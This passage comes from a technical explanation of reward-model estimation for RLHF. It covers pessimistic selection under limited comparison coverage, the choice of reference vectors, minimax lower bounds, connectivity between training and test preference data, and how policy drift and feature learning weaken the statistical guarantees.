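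This bound requires good coverage only of the best alternative, a*. The corresponding bound for a greedy choice is R times the length of φ(a*) − φ(â), so it also requires coverage of â, the alternative with the highest estimate. The same argument bounds the shortfall relative to any alternative, so the comparisons can cover another good alternative instead of a*.

With many prompts, the analyst scores a whole *policy*, a rule that assigns a response to each prompt. The penalty then applies to the average of φ − v over the prompts. This penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties for each prompt, so it is less cautious than penalising each prompt separately. If Σ_D isn't invertible, the analyst replaces it with Σ_D + λI, as in the error bound.

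The next table shows the rule applied to the lopsided design with 10,000 comparisons, in the unlucky case where B beat C. The reference is C, and R is the proven bound of 0.34 for weights of length at most 2.

| Alternative | True reward | Estimated reward | Penalty | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | 2.1 | 34.3 | −32.2 |
| B | −1 | 2.0 | 34.3 | −32.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.34 | −0.24 |

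The greedy choice, A, is worse than D by 1.0, and the pessimistic choice, C, is worse than D by 0.1. The pessimistic rule can't choose A or B at any sample size, because their penalty stays at about 34.3 as n grows. It switches from C to D once θ̂₂ exceeds R, which takes about 118,000 comparisons with the proven bound. With the 95% margin of the normal approximation, about 3,150 comparisons give an 80% chance of choosing D.

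In Zhu and colleagues' simulation of their version, described earlier, the greedy choice remained poor while the shortfall of the pessimistic choice fell towards zero. If R is taken from the proof above, the pessimistic rule would almost always pick C with the 500 or fewer comparisons used in the simulation. A shortfall below 0.1 therefore requires a narrower confidence set than the proof supplies.

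### Choosing the reference

The reference vector matters because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If people compare only A with B, the length of φ(A) is infinite because the comparisons give no information about the first weight, but the length of φ(A) − φ(B) is 1. As a rule of thumb, Zhu and colleagues recommend using the feature vector that appears most often in the data as the reference.

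In the lopsided design, that rule leads to a bad choice. B is the reference because it appears in every comparison. Measured from B, the lengths of C and D are about 100, so both have lower bounds far below zero, even if C won its comparison, while B's lower bound is zero. The pessimistic choice is therefore B, or A once θ̂₂ exceeds R, and it is worse than D by at least 1.0 at every sample size. The greedy choice does better because, with many comparisons of A with B, it is D about 73% of the time. Theorem 3.2 still holds, but it guarantees only that the shortfall is at most about 69.

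A reference is safer if people have compared it, directly or through shared features, with the alternatives likely to be good. The analyst can compute the lengths for several references from the features alone. The confidence set covers all reward differences at once, so the analyst may also choose the reference after seeing the answers.

### A limit on every method

Poor coverage limits every method of choosing, including pessimistic choice. Theorem 3.10 concerns problems in which the best policy's average feature vector has length at most Λ, measured from the origin. For Λ ≥ 2, more than six features and enough comparisons, every method has a worst-case shortfall of at least order

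Λ√(d/n).

The guarantee for pessimistic choice has the same order as the lower bound, apart from the factor 1/γ and a logarithm of 1/δ. Zhu and colleagues prove the lower bound by giving each of many prompts its own copy of the four alternatives in the running example. The printed proof needs a repair, because it makes both weights that matter for a prompt positive, so the response with both features is best in every case.

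Suppose the poorly tested weight is either Δ or −Δ and the other weight is at least Δ. Then A is best if the poorly tested weight is positive, and D is best if it is negative. With two features per prompt, there are d/2 prompts, and each gets 2n/d comparisons. If a fraction 2/Λ² of these test the uncertain weight, the analyst has 4n/(dΛ²) answers to determine its sign. When Δ = Λ√(d/(2n)), the two cases are so similar that any method errs with probability at least 0.09 if both signs are equally likely. Each mistake produces a shortfall of at least Δ, so the expected shortfall is at least about 0.065Λ√(d/n).

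To improve on this, the analyst must collect different comparisons. With the optimal designs described earlier, the analyst chooses comparisons in advance to limit the largest length over all candidate pairs.

### When pessimism fails

The guarantee depends on a valid confidence set. If the analyst sets the limit on the weights too low, or treats 100 correlated labels from each annotator as independent, R is too small and a lower bound may exceed the true lead. If the model is misspecified, the set surrounds the projected weights, which change with the mix of compared pairs. A very large R has a different drawback, since the rule then keeps choosing the reference, as it chose C in the table above.

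The comparisons must also cover a good alternative. In *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations and Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues construct a case with three alternatives and free scores where the comparisons do not. People often compare the worst alternative with the middle one, rarely the middle one with the best, and never the worst with the best. The better alternative wins every time, so the likelihood has no finite maximum and the estimate depends on the limit on the length of the score vector. If people compared only the worst and middle alternatives, a limit of 1 would give those two scores of −0.71 and 0.71 and leave the best at 0. The best alternative's few wins do not close this gap if people compare the first pair more than about 40 times as often as the second. The greedy choice is then the middle alternative, and so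 is the pessimistic choice, because the best alternative has the larger penalty.

Kim and colleagues show that a method requiring the estimated rewards to agree with every recorded answer finds the best alternative in this case. It succeeds because every answer is correct. In the lopsided design, the only answer about B and C is wrong 27% of the time, so a method that has to agree with it would rank B and C in the wrong order just as often.

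### Four preference datasets and one test set

Coverage also matters when people use a reward model on a different kind of comparison from the kind it was fitted to. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a *connectivity degree*. For linear rewards it is the smallest value, over all weight vectors w, of

(wᵀΣ_D w) / (wᵀΣ_T w),

where Σ_T is the comparison covariance of the test pairs. If the connectivity is κ, the mean squared error in the reward differences of the test pairs is at most 1/κ times the mean squared error for the training pairs.

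Large true reward differences also help, because a fitted model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in predicting the difference is smaller than the difference itself. For any threshold k, the share of test pairs ranked correctly is at least the share with a true difference of k or more, minus the mean squared error divided by k². If 90% of test pairs differ by at least 1 and the mean squared error is 0.1, the accuracy is at least 80%.

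The experiment with linear heads on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mentioned earlier, tested these two factors. Pukdee and colleagues evaluated all four heads on pairs from UltraFeedback, one of the four training datasets. Another reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, labeled the test pairs, so the accuracies measure agreement with that model, not with people. The table shows averages over five runs. The last column is √(1/κ), the largest factor by which the root-mean-square error can grow from training pairs to test pairs.

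| Training data | Average learned reward difference | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test accuracy | Largest growth in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.30 | 74.0% | 55 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.85 | 74.8% | 108 |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.14 | 78.4% | 26 |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 8.96 | 82.2% | 33 |

The two datasets with the highest connectivity gave the two highest accuracies. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to their emphasis on safety, since UltraFeedback covers general instructions. SHP has the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy, which they attribute to its smaller reward differences.

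Four datasets are too few to establish this explanation. If connectivity had nothing to do with accuracy, the two best-connected datasets would still have the highest accuracy one time in six. Two explanatory factors can also account for almost any pattern in four results. The datasets differ in subject matter and in how people labelled them, and UltraFeedback has an advantage because it matches the test set. As explained earlier, the learned reward differences may also exaggerate the true ones.

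The absolute values of connectivity are also hard to interpret. If training and test pairs come from the same distribution, connectivity should be 1, but for UltraFeedback it is below 0.001. Sampling error explains part of the gap, since with 4,096 normally distributed features and 10,000 training pairs, the smallest eigenvalue would be about 0.13 even if the analyst knew Σ_T exactly. The rest may come from a small test set or from features that are far from normal.

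A simulation by Pukdee and colleagues gives clearer evidence, because they knew the true rewards and varied one thing at a time. They used 16 items and a small neural network, and changed how they sampled the losing responses. Connectivity was about 4 when they sampled these almost uniformly, 0.03 when they strongly favoured low-reward responses, and 0.006 when they strongly favoured high-reward ones. Accuracy was reliably low when connectivity was low, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. This is expected, because connectivity measures the worst direction and the true rewards may not depend on it. In another test, sampling the losing responses to maximise connectivity improved accuracy when the true reward differences were large, but not when they were small.

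### When a policy generates new alternatives

Liu and colleagues point out that standard ranking models compare a fixed collection of items, whereas RLHF compares responses that a language model generates. Training the language model against the reward changes which responses it produces, but Σ_D describes only the old responses.

Suppose people compared A with B and B with C 500 times each, so the standard error of the illustration weight is 0.090. A policy trained on the fitted reward may learn to put ten illustrations into a correct response, where the old responses had at most one. If the feature counts illustrations, the new response differs from C by u = (0, 10). The length of u is 14.1, so the 1,000 comparisons estimate the new response's lead over C as precisely as five direct comparisons would. Under the linear model, the true lead is 1.0, and its estimate has a standard error of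 0.90. People who like one illustration may also dislike ten, and no pair in the dataset could reveal that.

Developers usually limit such changes with the penalty described earlier, τ times the divergence from a reference policy, typically the model before this stage of training. Liu and colleagues explain that without this penalty the policy may drift too far and exploit weaknesses of the reward model. Zhu and colleagues regard the penalty as a form of pessimism because it keeps the policy within the coverage of the data.

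In one idealised case, the connection is exact. Suppose the features of the reference policy's responses to each prompt are normally distributed with covariance matrix K, and people compared two independent responses to each prompt. With many comparisons, Σ_D is then close to 2K. Training shifts the average feature vector by Kθ̂/τ and leaves the covariance unchanged. The squared length of this shift, measured through Σ_D⁻¹, is

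θ̂ᵀKθ̂ / (2τ²),

which is also the divergence between the two policies. If the divergence is 9, the length is 3, and the estimated improvement in average reward is wrong by at most 3R.

This equality fails badly for rare features. Suppose one in 1,000 responses from the reference policy ends with a poem. About 20 of 10,000 comparisons would then test this feature. A policy that always ends with a poem has a divergence of only 6.9, but the squared length of the shift is about 500. The penalty treats this policy as fairly close to the reference, even though the data contain little evidence about poems.

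Errors in such weights can have large effects. If people are indifferent to the poem, the standard error of its estimated weight is about 0.45, and the estimate exceeds 0.7 about 6% of the time. With τ = 0.1, a weight of 0.7 multiplies the odds of a poem by e⁷, or about 1,100, so more than half of the responses would end with one. Among 1,000 equally rare features that people don't care about, about 60 would get an estimated weight above 0.7.

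The experiment with four datasets changed the training data, so it doesn't show how quickly accuracy falls as a policy moves away from the old responses. A developer can check this directly by asking people to compare pairs of the trained policy's responses. About 800 independent comparisons are enough to measure an accuracy near 75% to within three percentage points. The measured accuracy may be lower than on the old pairs even if the reward model is perfect, because the trained policy's responses may be closer in quality and people's choices between them less predictable.

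Fitting the model to these new answers improves coverage where the policy now needs it. However, the earlier answers shaped the policy and, through it, the choice of new pairs, so the combined data no longer have a fixed design. An analyst can keep the fixed-design bounds by fitting the weights to the newest batch alone, provided the developer chose the whole batch before collecting any of its answers. Given the earlier answers, the new pairs then don't depend on the new answers. This approach leaves the earlier comparisons out of the estimate.

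### When training changes the features

The analysis above assumes that the features stay fixed. Most developers train the network together with the reward head, and in that case θ* has no fixed meaning. If training replaces every feature vector φ with Mφ, for some invertible matrix M, the weights (Mᵀ)⁻¹θ give the same rewards as θ did before. Two trained models can therefore assign the same reward to every response with very different weights, so we can compare only their reward differences.

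Coverage also becomes harder to measure. The trained features depend on the answers, so a matrix Σ_D computed from those features is no longer a constant, and the proof of the error bound doesn't apply.

Theorem A.2 of Zhu and colleagues is the bound for nonlinear rewards mentioned earlier. If α₁ and α₂ are the limits on the size of the reward's first and second derivatives, the error is at most a constant times

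√[ (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + (λ + α₂/γ + α₁α₂B)B² ].

For a linear reward, α₂ is zero and the bound reduces to the earlier one. Otherwise, the terms with α₂ remain however large n is. Suppose all rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that γ is 0.105, and take B = 2, α₁ = 1 and λ = 0. With α₂ = 0.01, the square root can't fall below 0.68. Lowering that minimum to 0.1 would require an α₂ of about 0.0002. The theorem's error measure also depends on the derivatives of the reward at the true parameters, which the analyst doesn't know.

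These remaining terms may come from the proof rather than the estimator. Zhu and colleagues show that the true parameters still minimise the expected loss when the reward is nonlinear, so they remain a best fit even with unlimited data. Other parameters may give the same loss, though, and an optimiser may stop before reaching the minimum.

The developer can recover the linear theory by splitting the comparisons in half. They train the network on the first half, freeze it, and fit a new head to the second half. If the answers in the two halves are independent, the features can be treated as fixed when fitting the head, so the earlier bounds apply to it. If the true reward isn't linear in the frozen features, the bounds describe the head's distance from the projected weights. Each step uses only half of the data, but the developer can compute the coverage of any response the policy generates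 before asking people to judge it.
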